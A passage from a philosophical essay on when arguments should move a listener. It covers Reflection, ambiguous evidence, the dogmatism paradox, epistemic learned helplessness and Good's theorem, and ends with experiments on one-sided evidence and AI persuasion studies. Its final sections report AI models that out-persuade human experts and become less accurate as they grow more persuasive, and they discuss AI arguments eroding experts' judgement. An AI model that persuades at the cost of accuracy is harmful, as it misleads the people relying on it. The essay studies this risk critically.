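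It isn't always clear which kind of change to expect. Briggs describes an agnostic who may enrol at a university where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, and who expects to become a theist there. The university might ruin his standards, teach him to notice a kind of evidence he had been missing, or do some of each. Someone could likewise defend the AI's book as teaching its reader to see what Zoroastrians see, but the reader knows that the AI could just as effectively teach him to see Zeus.

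### "I was lucky"

In *On self-deception*, the convert answers that he happened to pick the right book. His friend objects that he is claiming to have won the lottery. The convert agrees. He says the chance was low beforehand, but some people do win, and now that he has won, the probability is close to 1.

A lottery winner can reason like this because losing tickets look different from winning ones. Suppose one ticket in ten million wins, and the chance of misreading a losing ticket as the winner is one in a billion. Someone whose numbers appear to match should then be about 99% sure he has won. In the library, people who pick a book for a false religion are convinced too. If twenty people each read a different book, there would be about twenty converts, each saying he had been lucky, and if the religions contradict one another, at most one of them would be right.

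He could reply that he is relying on the book's arguments, which his friend hasn't read, and that his conversion itself is irrelevant. He is now 99% confident in Zoroastrianism, so he is also 99% confident that he picked the right book. Those credences are consistent, which makes his reply harder to answer than it looks.

But the convert does treat two very similar books differently. He doesn't count the atheist book's power to convince him as a reason to become an atheist. Before he opened the Zoroastrian book, he knew it had the same power, and he judged that even if he ended up 99% confident in Zoroastrianism, it would still have only about a 1% chance of being true. He is now 99% confident, so by his own earlier judgement he should go back to about 1%. To stay at 99%, he would need to point to something in the book that he hadn't allowed for and that the other books couldn't match. He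 mentions only one such thing, that Ahura Mazda might have fixed the dice, and on the earlier figures that would put him at just under 3%.

### When you can't tell what the evidence supports

Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that if people had to distrust every belief they could have predicted, they would have to distrust a great many ordinary beliefs. One of his examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Cohen had no view on whether philosophers could legitimately distinguish statements that are true by meaning alone from other truths. Most students at Oxford thought they could and most at Harvard thought they couldn't, so he could predict which way each university would move him. Dorst also expected Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* to make him more optimistic about the economic system and Thomas Piketty's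 *Capital* to make him less so, and he read both.

Dorst thinks that shifts like these can be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, which in his sense means that you should be unsure what credence it supports. His main example is a word puzzle. A player has seven seconds to decide whether some letters and blanks, such as P?A?ET, can form an English word. (These can: PLANET.) A fair coin determines whether she gets a puzzle with a solution, so she starts at 50%. Suppose she finds the word half the time when there is one. A standard Bayesian who doesn't find a word should lower her credence to 1/3. Dorst adds that a solvable puzzle may contain subtle hints that it is "word-like". If it does, she should be more confident than 1/3 even though she has found nothing:

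| What happens | Probability | Credence on the standard model | Credence on Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

On Dorst's model, she can expect her rational credence to rise by 8 percentage points on average. She has good reason to accept this, because the model never leaves her further from the truth than the standard one does, and it leaves her closer when she misses a word. The model requires that she can't be sure whether the puzzle is word-like, because if she were sure, she would know whether there was a word.

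Dorst proves that this uncertainty is essential. If rational people could always be sure what their rational credences were, they could expect an update to improve their accuracy and decisions only if it obeyed Reflection.

Dorst also ran an experiment in which each participant saw four puzzles, one per coin toss. Some participants got a solvable puzzle only if the coin had landed heads, and others only if it had landed tails. The average credence in heads ended at 57.7% in the heads group and 36.3% in the tails group. As a control, Dorst showed other participants marbles drawn from one of two urns. One urn held a black marble and a red one, and the other held two reds. A black marble shows which urn it came from, and a red one is weak evidence, but neither is ambiguous. The credences of the two groups in this condition diverged much less.

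The control makes it unlikely that participants simply underreact to weak evidence. But players who follow the standard model with a wrong estimate of their own skill could also produce averages like these. Suppose a player finds 80% of the words but thinks she finds only 50%. When she finds nothing, she lowers her credence to 1/3, which isn't far enough, and her average credence is 60%. Dorst notes that the experiment shows only that he could predict how participants would shift, not that they could have predicted it.

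A defender of Reflection might also ask why the player can't use her own hunch as evidence. If she notices she feels two-thirds confident, and knows how often puzzles that feel like this have solutions, she can update on the feeling by Bayes' rule, and her average confidence will return to 50%. Dorst thinks objections of this kind assume that anyone who can distinguish two situations at all can distinguish them with certainty. He also says a person may know exactly how confident she is and still doubt whether she ought to be. This seems true of people, so the dispute is partly about how much self-knowledge a rational person must have.

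### Rigged inquiry

Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, had already noticed the connection between ambiguity and predictable shifts, but he took it as an argument against ambiguity. He asks whether someone who wants to believe he is popular could investigate honestly and still expect the evidence to support that belief. Derek Parfit thought something like this was possible, and suggested that a person who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

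Salow replies that choosing which books to read doesn't bias your evidence, because a creationist book counts against evolution only if the facts in it fit the theory worse than you expected. He accepts that selective reading may well change people's minds, but only because they forget to allow for the selection. Printing one side's case in Comic Sans might also change their minds, but it isn't a way of gathering evidence.

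If evidence can be ambiguous, however, there seems to be a way to rig an inquiry. Some philosophers hold that when you see a red wall in normal light, you have conclusive evidence that it is red, but when you see a white wall lit by a red lamp, you lack that evidence and can't tell that you lack it. You could then ask a friend who knows whether you are popular to paint a white wall red if you are, and to shine a red light on it if you aren't. On this view, if you are popular, looking at the wall gives you proof of it, and if you aren't, your credence stays where it was. If you start at 50%, your expected credence after looking is 75%, with no risk of it falling.

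Salow finds this absurd. He concludes that you must always be able to tell from your evidence what your evidence is, so if you haven't received proof that the wall is red, you are in a position to know that you haven't. Dorst, who credits Salow as an inspiration, uses an example with the same structure and the same 75% to show that a rational person can violate Reflection. He considers such an update an improvement because it either brings you to the truth or leaves your belief unchanged.

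One reply to Salow is that the plan defeats itself, because once you know about the lamp, even a wall that really is red no longer gives you proof. Salow answers that if you already have good reason to think you are popular, the lamp might be very unlikely, and it is then hard to see how your situation differs from looking at any other wall. He also mentions a possible compromise between the two views, in which evidence doesn't always reveal itself but rational people must always be sure that theirs does and will, so they could never plan to exploit an exception.

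Salow also considers cases that seem more natural than the wall. You are waiting in a café for a friend you haven't seen since school. Several strangers look vaguely familiar, but when she walks in you recognise her at once. A merely vague familiarity is evidence that someone isn't your friend, though it may seem to be no evidence either way. It would rule them out if you knew beforehand that you would recognise her, and would still count somewhat against them if you didn't. So you could expect evidence against someone's being your friend as well as evidence for it. The same reasoning is less convincing for the word puzzle, because the player knows that she misses words and can't say exactly how wordlike a puzzle looks to her.

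### How far ambiguity could move the library's reader

Even if Dorst is right, you can't rationally expect to go from 1% to 99% in a single step. Dorst counts an update as rational only if you would now trust your later self to make your decisions. That trust requires you to think that whenever you end up at least 99% confident of a claim, it has at least a 99% chance of being true. So if you are 99% sure that you will end up that confident of a claim, you must already be at least 98% confident of it. This is the p/q limit again, and it holds for every update you trust in this way, even one that violates Reflection. It also means that if you start at p, you can expect your later confidence to average at most p × (1 + ln(1/p)), which is 5.6% when p is 1%.

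Many small shifts in credence can add up to a large one. Suppose the player does 100 word puzzles, each with its own coin. In a typical run, 50 of the coins land heads and she finds half of the 50 words. On Dorst's model, her credences for the 100 coins then average 58%. If she treats the coins as independent, her credence that more than half of them landed heads will rise from 46% before the puzzles to about 97%, although exactly half did. She could have predicted this increase before she started.

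She couldn't trust this whole process in advance, so Dorst has to relax his standard to call it rational. He requires only that each step should improve her accuracy on the questions she ought to care about, and he lets her forget the letters of each puzzle once she has formed an opinion on it. Forgetting them keeps ambiguity from building up and making the next puzzle untrustworthy. At each stage she then expects the next puzzle to make her more accurate and the later ones to make her less accurate, but she knows that after the next one she will want to do another.

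Dorst thinks arguments can work this way, by making evidence for their own side easier to recognise than evidence against it. The library story's author imagined the reader raising his credence a little with each chapter. If the reader forgot the details and kept only the opinion each chapter gave him, he might always have good reason to read the next chapter, even though he had good reason never to start the book.

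## Whether one may refuse to be moved, or refuse to listen

A reader who has good reason not to read the AI's book can leave it closed. If he reads it, he can hold firm, keeping his old credence whatever it contains, or he can discount its arguments, updating only as much as is warranted given how the AI chose them. With the library's AI, discounting gives a credence of 1.04%, almost the same as the 1% from holding firm. The two differ more when an argument would have been hard to make for a false claim. For example, a reader who discounts would accept a proof he could check, but a reader who holds firm would not.

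Philosophers writing about holding firm and refusing to listen have mostly asked whether you have to take arguments against a claim seriously if you already know the claim is true.

### The dogmatism paradox

Saul Kripke presented a puzzle about this in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published it in 1973. Suppose you know a claim is true. Any evidence against it is evidence against a truth, so you know the evidence is misleading. You should ignore evidence you know is misleading. So once you know something, you may ignore all future evidence against it.

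The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* shows how bad this would be with an example from Roy Sorensen. You know that your car is in the parking lot. Doug, a reliable colleague, says he saw someone tow a car just like yours. By Kripke's reasoning, his report is misleading, so you ignore it. You could then ignore a phone call from the towing service, and even your failure to see the car when you get to the lot.

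Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. You know now that any such report would be misleading. But once Doug has made his report, you may no longer know where your car is. In that case, you also no longer know that he is wrong.

Suppose, for example, that you are 99% sure your car is still there. Doug would make his report half the time if the car were gone, and 1% of the time if it were still there, because he might see a similar one. So there is a 0.5% chance that the car is gone and he reports it. Before he speaks, you can therefore be 99.5% sure that "either Doug won't report this, or his report will be misleading." But nearly all of that confidence comes from the cases in which he reports nothing. Once he makes the report, you can be only 66% sure that it is misleading. Sorensen calls this kind of knowledge useless because you lose it when you learn the fact that would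 let you apply it.

Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, denies that you ever knew that all evidence against what you know would be misleading. He imagines a student, Elena, who knows from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow. If a trustworthy friend told her that the teacher had cancelled it, she would believe the friend. So she doesn't believe that all evidence against the exam would be misleading. She isn't in a position to know it either, since she can see that some possible evidence would be too strong to dismiss. In the car example, this means that the figure that matters is the 66%, which you can work out before Doug says anything.

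Evidence too weak to destroy knowledge is harder to deal with. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objected that, on Harman's view, you should lower your confidence a little in response to weak evidence even while you still know that it is misleading, which sounds bizarre. But ignoring such evidence is worse. Suppose someone who is 99% sure of a claim meets twenty independent pieces of evidence against it, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Together they should lower her confidence to 72%. If she dismisses each one as it arrives, on the grounds that she still knows the claim is true, she will stay at 99%.

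Rachel Fraser has pointed out that people can even gain confidence this way. When the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with tiny charged droplets, he discounted some drops because their values were implausibly far from the rest. This made his measurement more precise, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1923. Fraser thinks purifying data like this is viciously circular. A defender could say Millikan was throwing out jigsaw pieces that came from another box, and sometimes that is the right description. But someone who decides which pieces are strays by whether they fit the picture she expects can't then use the finished picture as evidence that she expected the right one.

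### Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the mistake

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl accepts the conclusion that Harman tried to avoid. In his book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), he argues that you should sometimes refuse to be persuaded by an argument even when every step seems compelling and you can't find a flaw.

In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl (2024) gives the argument in three steps. First, you can know that a claim is true while facing an apparently flawless argument against it, as most people do when they face Zeno's arguments that nothing moves. Second, you should do whatever your knowledge gives you a decisive reason to do, so if you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink it. Third, the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it persuade you. Fantl means this to cover disputed questions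 too, such as whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, whether vaccines are safe and whether God exists.

Few people would object to someone who remains unmoved by Zeno's arguments. Doing the same on disputed questions needs more justification, which Fantl provides by arguing that it is unsurprising to meet an argument that looks flawless. Gregory Stoutenburg, reviewing *The Limitations of the Open Mind* for The Philosophical Quarterly, compares this to seeing a coin land heads twice in a row. A fair coin often does this, so it is weak evidence that the coin is biased. Clever people can devise arguments for false conclusions that an amateur can't fault, so an amateur who meets a seemingly flawless argument has only weak evidence that its conclusion is true.

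This leads Fantl to the odd conclusion that an amateur can be better placed than an expert to keep her knowledge. Suppose both are 99% sure of a claim, and neither finds a mistake in an argument against it that would be sound if the claim were false. If the amateur misses the mistake in 95% of unsound arguments of this kind, her confidence should fall only to 98.95%. If the expert misses it in 5% of them, her confidence should fall to 83%.

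This calculation supports discounting better than it supports holding firm. By its result, the amateur should lower her confidence by about a twentieth of a percentage point, whereas Fantl thinks that someone who knows the argument is misleading should not lower hers at all. Stoutenburg ends his review by suggesting that we may have to choose between dogmatism and the sceptical view that we don't know such controversial claims. A listener who thinks in credences has another option, since she can be 99% sure of a claim and still lower her confidence by as much as each argument against it warrants.

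Nathan Ballantyne objected that the amateur should ask what an expert would do. An expert who found the argument flawless would lower her confidence, so perhaps the amateur should do the same. Fantl answers that the argument would look good to the amateur in any case, because she doesn't really understand it, and that an expert could presumably find the mistake. That seems right, as long as she doesn't know what the experts found. The reviewer of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines an amateur who watches an expert change her mind after failing to find the mistake. The reviewer thinks Fantl's view would let the amateur still know what the expert no longer knows, which can't be right. Fantl has since granted that the amateur may lose her knowledge in this case. On the figures above, the expert's failure should lower the amateur's confidence to about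 83% as well.

The same reviewer thinks that Fantl's examples depend mostly on trust in experts. The reviewer can't find the flaw in the logician Graham Priest's argument that some contradictions are true, but rejects it because most logicians do. Without knowing that, the reviewer thinks, it would be hard to keep claiming to know that Priest is wrong. Also, an amateur who can't tell good arguments against a climate theory from bad ones probably can't judge the arguments for it either. Fantl replies that people can be amateurs about one kind of evidence and not another. They might know how to judge what a witness says but not a statistical analysis. But they would then need some reason to think that the evidence they can judge is typical of the rest.

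People who only think they know something can misapply Fantl's principle. Fantl compares the principle to the rule that it is safe to fire an empty gun, which is true even though people who wrongly think a gun is empty will misapply it. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't help a listener who can't tell whether she knows. In *On self-deception*, the convert refuses to open the atheist book partly because he now considers it misleading. If Zoroastrianism is false, he doesn't know that it is true, so Fantl's principle doesn't apply to him. But he would apply it anyway, and the AI's first book, having convinced him, would keep him from reading the second.

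Fantl also thinks that people who won't change their minds should often stay out of the discussion. If they admit that nothing will move them, they will convince nobody, and if they pretend to be open to persuasion, they deceive the other person. In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), Miriam Schleifer McCormick replies that when harmful false beliefs are spreading, we have good reason to engage with at least some of the people who hold them. Fantl agrees that it is probably possible to do this honestly and well, but finds it very difficult himself.

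### When every argument is convincing

The amateur in the example knows how often unsound arguments fool her. Most people don't, but *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, describes how he found out. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's new history of the ancient world, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had ever agreed with Velikovsky. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he went back and forth for several more rounds.

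He escaped by reading other eccentric historians. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and others to a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they contradicted one another. He concluded that he was "obviously just gullible in the field of ancient history" and decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now shows him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different from what historians think, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

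Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian action, since an argument's convincingness is no evidence if false arguments are just as convincing as true ones. We can roughly estimate how close he is to that point from his reading. At most one of the four theories can be true, so at least three false ones convinced him. If he first considered all possible rates of being convinced by false theories equally likely, three out of three puts his estimated rate at 80%. Even if a true theory would certainly convince him, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, and should raise a credence of 1% to about 1.2%. That is close to ignoring the argument, but it doesn't justify his refusal to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right.

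He needs a prior to go back to, and he gets it from the historians. This fits the reviewer's point about Priest. A person who knows she can't judge the arguments in a field, and doesn't know what the people who can judge them think, has no good reason to keep the view she happened to start with.

Alexander himself applies the policy only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. But he thinks most people should use it much more widely, because salesmen and politicians could otherwise talk them into anything. He also suspects that clever people who have never lost an argument are at particular risk. He mentions a study which found that terrorists were disproportionately well-off and educated, and that many were engineers. He suggests that a good enough engineer may never have had to learn that a good argument can lead to a terrible conclusion.

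### Whether free evidence can be worth refusing

Kripke noticed that Harman's reply leaves a loophole for the dogmatist. You may lose your knowledge when you hear Doug's report, but you still have it now, so you could decide to avoid Doug. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar complaint about Fantl's view. If you know that George Washington was the first US president and hear that a group of historians is about to deny it on television, you could change the channel before they start. The reviewer calls this "ostrich epistemology".

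In *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, Salow (2024) argues that someone who really believes her car is in the lot should also believe that Doug won't report it missing, so she has no reason to avoid him. If she thought he might well report it missing while it was still there, she wouldn't trust his report, and it wouldn't change her mind.

Salow allows that there may be exceptions. Suppose you lift a suitcase and judge that it weighs about 15 kg. You might reasonably believe that it weighs less than 18 kg but leave open that it weighs more than 17.5 kg. If you then learned that it weighed more than 17.5 kg, you would no longer be entitled to believe that it weighs less than 18 kg. A dogmatist would say that since the suitcase does weigh less than 18 kg, learning more could only do harm. Salow answers that learning more would make a difference only if the suitcase weighed over 17.5 kg, and if it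 does, you have no good reason to think it weighs less than 18 kg.

A more common answer to the dogmatist relies on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, though Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note he never published. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains the proof. An agent has to choose among several acts, and can first make an observation that costs nothing. For each act j and each result k, let f(j, k) be the probability of the result multiplied by the expected utility of the act given that result. If she chooses without looking, the best she can expect is the largest value of Σₖ f(j, k) for any single act j. If she looks first, she can choose the best act for each result, and expects

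Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

She could always look and then do what she would have done without looking, so looking can't lower her expected utility. Looking raises it unless the same act would be best, or tied for best, whatever she sees, as acquitting was for the judge in the prosecutor example.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines what the proof presupposes. Several of the proof's assumptions fail for the library's reader. Good assumes that the observation is free, but Alexander estimates that he would need thirty years of study to judge theories of the ancient Near East for himself. Good also assumes that the agent is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that rationality can require an agent who is uncertain about this to turn down free, relevant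 evidence. Teachers turn down evidence in this way when they mark essays without looking at the names, which they might give too much weight. If the book works by damaging the reader's reasoning, like the booth that modifies brains, reading it isn't simply an observation.

Suppose the reader must decide whether to devote his life to Zoroastrianism, and his credence that it is true is 1%. Devoting his life to it gains him 20 units of utility if it is true and loses him 10 if it is false. Otherwise he gains and loses nothing. As before, the AI writes a compelling book 99% of the time for a true religion and 95% of the time for a false one. One book in ten for a true religion also contains a proof that he would recognise if he were reasoning well, and no book for a false religion contains one.

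| What he does | Average result if Zoroastrianism is true | Average result if it is false | Expected utility now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the book closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads it and holds firm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads it and discounts correctly | +2 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Reads it and believes it if it is compelling | +19.8 | −9.5 | −9.21 |

If he could be certain of discounting correctly, he should read the book, by Good's theorem. But he can't decide which of the last two rows will apply. If he thinks there is an even chance that the book will overwhelm him, he should leave it closed, because reading it has an expected utility of −4.6. Declining is best whenever that chance is more than about 1 in 460. Holding firm would be just as safe, but only if he could be sure of doing it, and he has no reason to be more confident of that than of his ability to discount.

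Kripke's dogmatist expects to respond correctly to the evidence and avoids it anyway, whereas the library's reader expects to respond badly. Salow notes that avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic if you expect to handle it irrationally. But anyone can say this about an argument they would rather not hear, just as anyone can dismiss an argument as filtered, so they need a specific reason to expect to handle it badly. The library's reader has an excellent one, but most people deciding whether to read an article by a political opponent don't.

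### What refusal costs

All three policies protect the reader from true arguments as well as false ones. If Zoroastrianism is true, a reader who leaves the book closed will stay at 1%, and so will one who reads it and holds firm. A reader who discounts its arguments will stay close to 1% unless the book contains the proof. A reader who leaves the book closed also can't find out whether it is weak, and its weakness would have been good evidence against Zoroastrianism.

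Ordinary people who adopt Alexander's policy keep whatever beliefs they began with, including bad ones. He points out that in some circles, "astrology doesn't work" is the belief that sounds weird. Doctors follow a less risky version of the policy. They ignore most exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, but change their minds after enough further studies and meta-analyses, and institutions sort through the results for them. This delays their acceptance of surprising claims that are true, but doesn't prevent it.

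Most people can safely refuse to listen, but only because a few others still judge individual arguments and can usually tell when one is good. Alexander thinks that people who never develop epistemic learned helplessness are more likely to become homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

One worry about very persuasive AI is that it could take away experts' ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. At present, an expert who finds an argument in her field convincing has good evidence that it is correct. Suppose that 90% of arguments for true claims convince her and 10% of arguments for false ones do. If she has 20% credence in a surprising claim and then finds the argument for it convincing, she should raise her credence to 69%. Now suppose that half the arguments she sees come from an AI that convinces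 her 90% of the time whether or not its claim is true. If she can't tell which arguments these are, half of all arguments for false claims will convince her, and a convincing argument should raise her credence only to 31%. She would have to distrust her own conviction almost as much as Alexander distrusts his in ancient history, and progress in her field would slow down.

One objection is that an AI this persuasive would probably know more than any human expert, so human experts would no longer matter to progress. That may be true of discoveries, but people would still have to decide whether to believe the AI, and its knowledge doesn't guarantee its honesty. The expert would do better if she knew where each argument came from. She could then give the AI's arguments no weight, and a convincing argument from a colleague who hadn't used the AI would still bring her to 69%.

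## Experiments on listeners, and on machines that argue

An expert who knows how often bad arguments convince her can work out how much weight to give to being convinced. Most people keep no such record, so only experiments can show whether they discount arguments by about the right amount. One test follows from conservation of expected evidence. An experimenter takes many disputes and tosses a coin to decide which side's arguments each listener hears. If listeners know roughly how good such arguments tend to be, a strong case will move them towards the side they hear and a weak one will move them away, and these effects should cancel out over many disputes. Listeners who heard only the plaintiff should then be no more favourable to the plaintiff, on average, than listeners who heard only the defendant.

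### Predicting a verdict from one side's arguments

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, ran a small version of this test with six legal disputes based on real cases. In one, a union representative visits a drugstore to talk to employees on the shop floor, as he has done for three years. The manager tells him he will be arrested unless he leaves or meets them in a back room during their breaks. He refuses, the police handcuff him, and he sues the store for false arrest.

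Students read a paragraph of background on each case. Some then read only the plaintiff's arguments or only the defendant's, some read both, and some read neither. They predicted how many of twenty other students, who had read both sides, had found for the plaintiff. They also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number.

The researchers made it easy for participants to allow for the side they didn't see. They told participants repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides, and that each participant's side had been chosen at random. The arguments added no facts to the background and were fairly predictable from it. Anyone who had read about the arrest could guess that the plaintiff would complain of intimidation and the store would point to its contract with the union.

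| What participants read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff | Width of the 90% range | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Both | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

Reading one side instead of the other changed the prediction by an average of 2.8 votes out of 20 (14 percentage points). With only six disputes, differences in the strength of the cases can't be relied on to average out, but the gap favoured the side participants had read in all six. It ranged from half a vote to almost six votes and was largest when both sides were persuasive and evenly matched, which is when a listener most needs to hear the other side.

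People who had read one side also gave narrower ranges than people who had read both, but their predictions were no more accurate. Brenner and colleagues argue that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available information is. One side's case is more consistent than two cases that contradict each other.

Spoken arguments seemed to have a larger effect. When 203 students watched actors deliver four-minute speeches for two of the cases, the gap was 4.9 votes, compared with an average of 3.6 for the written versions of the same cases.

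In the last experiment, half of the participants were first asked whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read, and then made their prediction. The question reduced the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, they expected the other side's arguments to be only slightly weaker. So they already had an opinion that would have corrected most of their error, but they didn't use it until they were asked about it.

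### Numbers missing from the screen

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) uses a task with a correct answer, whereas nobody can calculate exactly how far a lawyer's speech should move a juror. A computer draws six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the participant estimates their average. She sees one of them and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. The computer then shows her all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as her guess. If there are fewer than three of those, it adds others until she has seen three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. They could earn up to €18 for an accurate estimate.

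In one round, the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110 to anyone who had guessed high. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

A participant who forgot about the missing numbers would average the four on her screen and get 130. The average answer was 119. Enke gave a control group the same information but showed a 70 in place of each missing number, and their average answer was just under 110. So people could do the arithmetic when they could see all six numbers.

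Enke scored each answer from 0 (the correct estimate) to 1 (the average of the visible numbers). Over eight rounds, the answers of people with missing numbers averaged 0.49, about half the full correction. About half of the participants followed a rule consistent enough to identify, however, and 87% of these either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. An arguer who selects his evidence may therefore influence some listeners a great deal and others hardly at all, and an average discount would describe neither group well.

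Participants who didn't correct for the selection might have found it too hard to work out what the rule implied, or they might never have thought about the missing numbers. Enke ran several more experiments to find out which. In one, the computer chose the hidden numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for. Participants only had to remember that the numbers they couldn't see would average about 100, but many still averaged only the visible ones.

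In another experiment, Enke made the visible numbers more awkward. One group's numbers were all 70 or 130, while the other group's numbers above 100 could be 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 or 150. In both groups, anyone who had guessed high could infer that every missing number was a 70, so the correction was equally easy. But people with the awkward numbers ignored the missing ones substantially more often, even though they spent longer on the task. An on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers reduced this neglect by about half.

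These results suggest that most of the people who failed to correct for the missing numbers had never thought about them. If arguments work the same way, an arguer could weaken a listener's discount just by keeping her busy. Someone reading a long book full of unfamiliar claims may have little attention left for the books the AI could have written instead.

Some participants first practiced on six similar estimates and learned the correct average after each pair, but they neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else.

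### Silence and other people's successes

In Enke's task, a computer followed a fixed rule, whereas in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one participant decided whether to disclose private information to another. In theory, listeners should treat silence as bad news, which should lead senders to disclose everything except the worst news. In the experiment, senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many listeners were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback.

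This mistake gives more people a reason to stay silent. In the earlier example, sellers have products with a quality from 1 to 5. If buyers value a silent product at 2.5, a seller with a 2 will stay silent along with the seller who has a 1. Silent products then have an average quality of 1.5, so buyers pay for one point more quality than they get.

Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they expected the other side to do. On average, the people with the information correctly predicted what the listeners would do, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. So an arguer with ordinary human abilities can predict how much a listener will discount silence, and use that prediction to decide what to withhold.

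The more skilfully someone selects evidence, the more they mislead listeners who ignore the selection. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found this in an investment game where participants learned from the results of others' investments. Participants neglected selection, and erred more when the other investors were more sophisticated. Suppose half of all possible investments succeed. If others choose at random, about half of their investments will succeed too, and an observer who takes that as the overall success rate will be right. If they choose well enough to succeed 90% of the time, an observer who ignores how they chose will think that 90% of all possible investments succeed.

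Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, modeled credulous and vigilant listeners. In their example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most didn't. A credulous listener assumes he is trying to inform her. A vigilant listener considers what else he could have said. She reasons that he would have said most patients improved if they had, so she treats his weaker statement as evidence against the drug.

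In the model, credulous listeners learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are easy to mislead. Vigilant listeners take longer but come closer to the truth, even when the speaker cares only about persuading them. Vigilance therefore has a drawback when most speakers are honest. It also requires listeners to think of what the speaker could have said but didn't, and many of Enke's participants didn't do this without a reminder.

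### AI against expert persuaders

Two large studies published in 2025 found that chatbots can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, in Science, tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Models became more persuasive mainly when prompts or extra training got them to provide more information, but when these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce accuracy. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, in Nature, found that chatbots could change people's preferences between election candidates more than video advertisements typically do.

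These studies didn't show how chatbots compare with people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the change in ratings against a control group who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

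The humans had considerable help. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, voted on which proposals to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win £1,000. A group of laypeople had qualified through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 contestants. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

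| Persuader | Number | Average shift towards the proposal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The AI did better than every group, and no individual's estimated effect was reliably above the AI's average. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater who had been coached. The coaching gave debaters eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI, read its instructions, and see which of their own conversations had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. They made about 50% more factual claims afterwards, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

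In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

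Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include something that matters to a particular listener, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation, because the slowed-down AI still made more than twice as many as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive.

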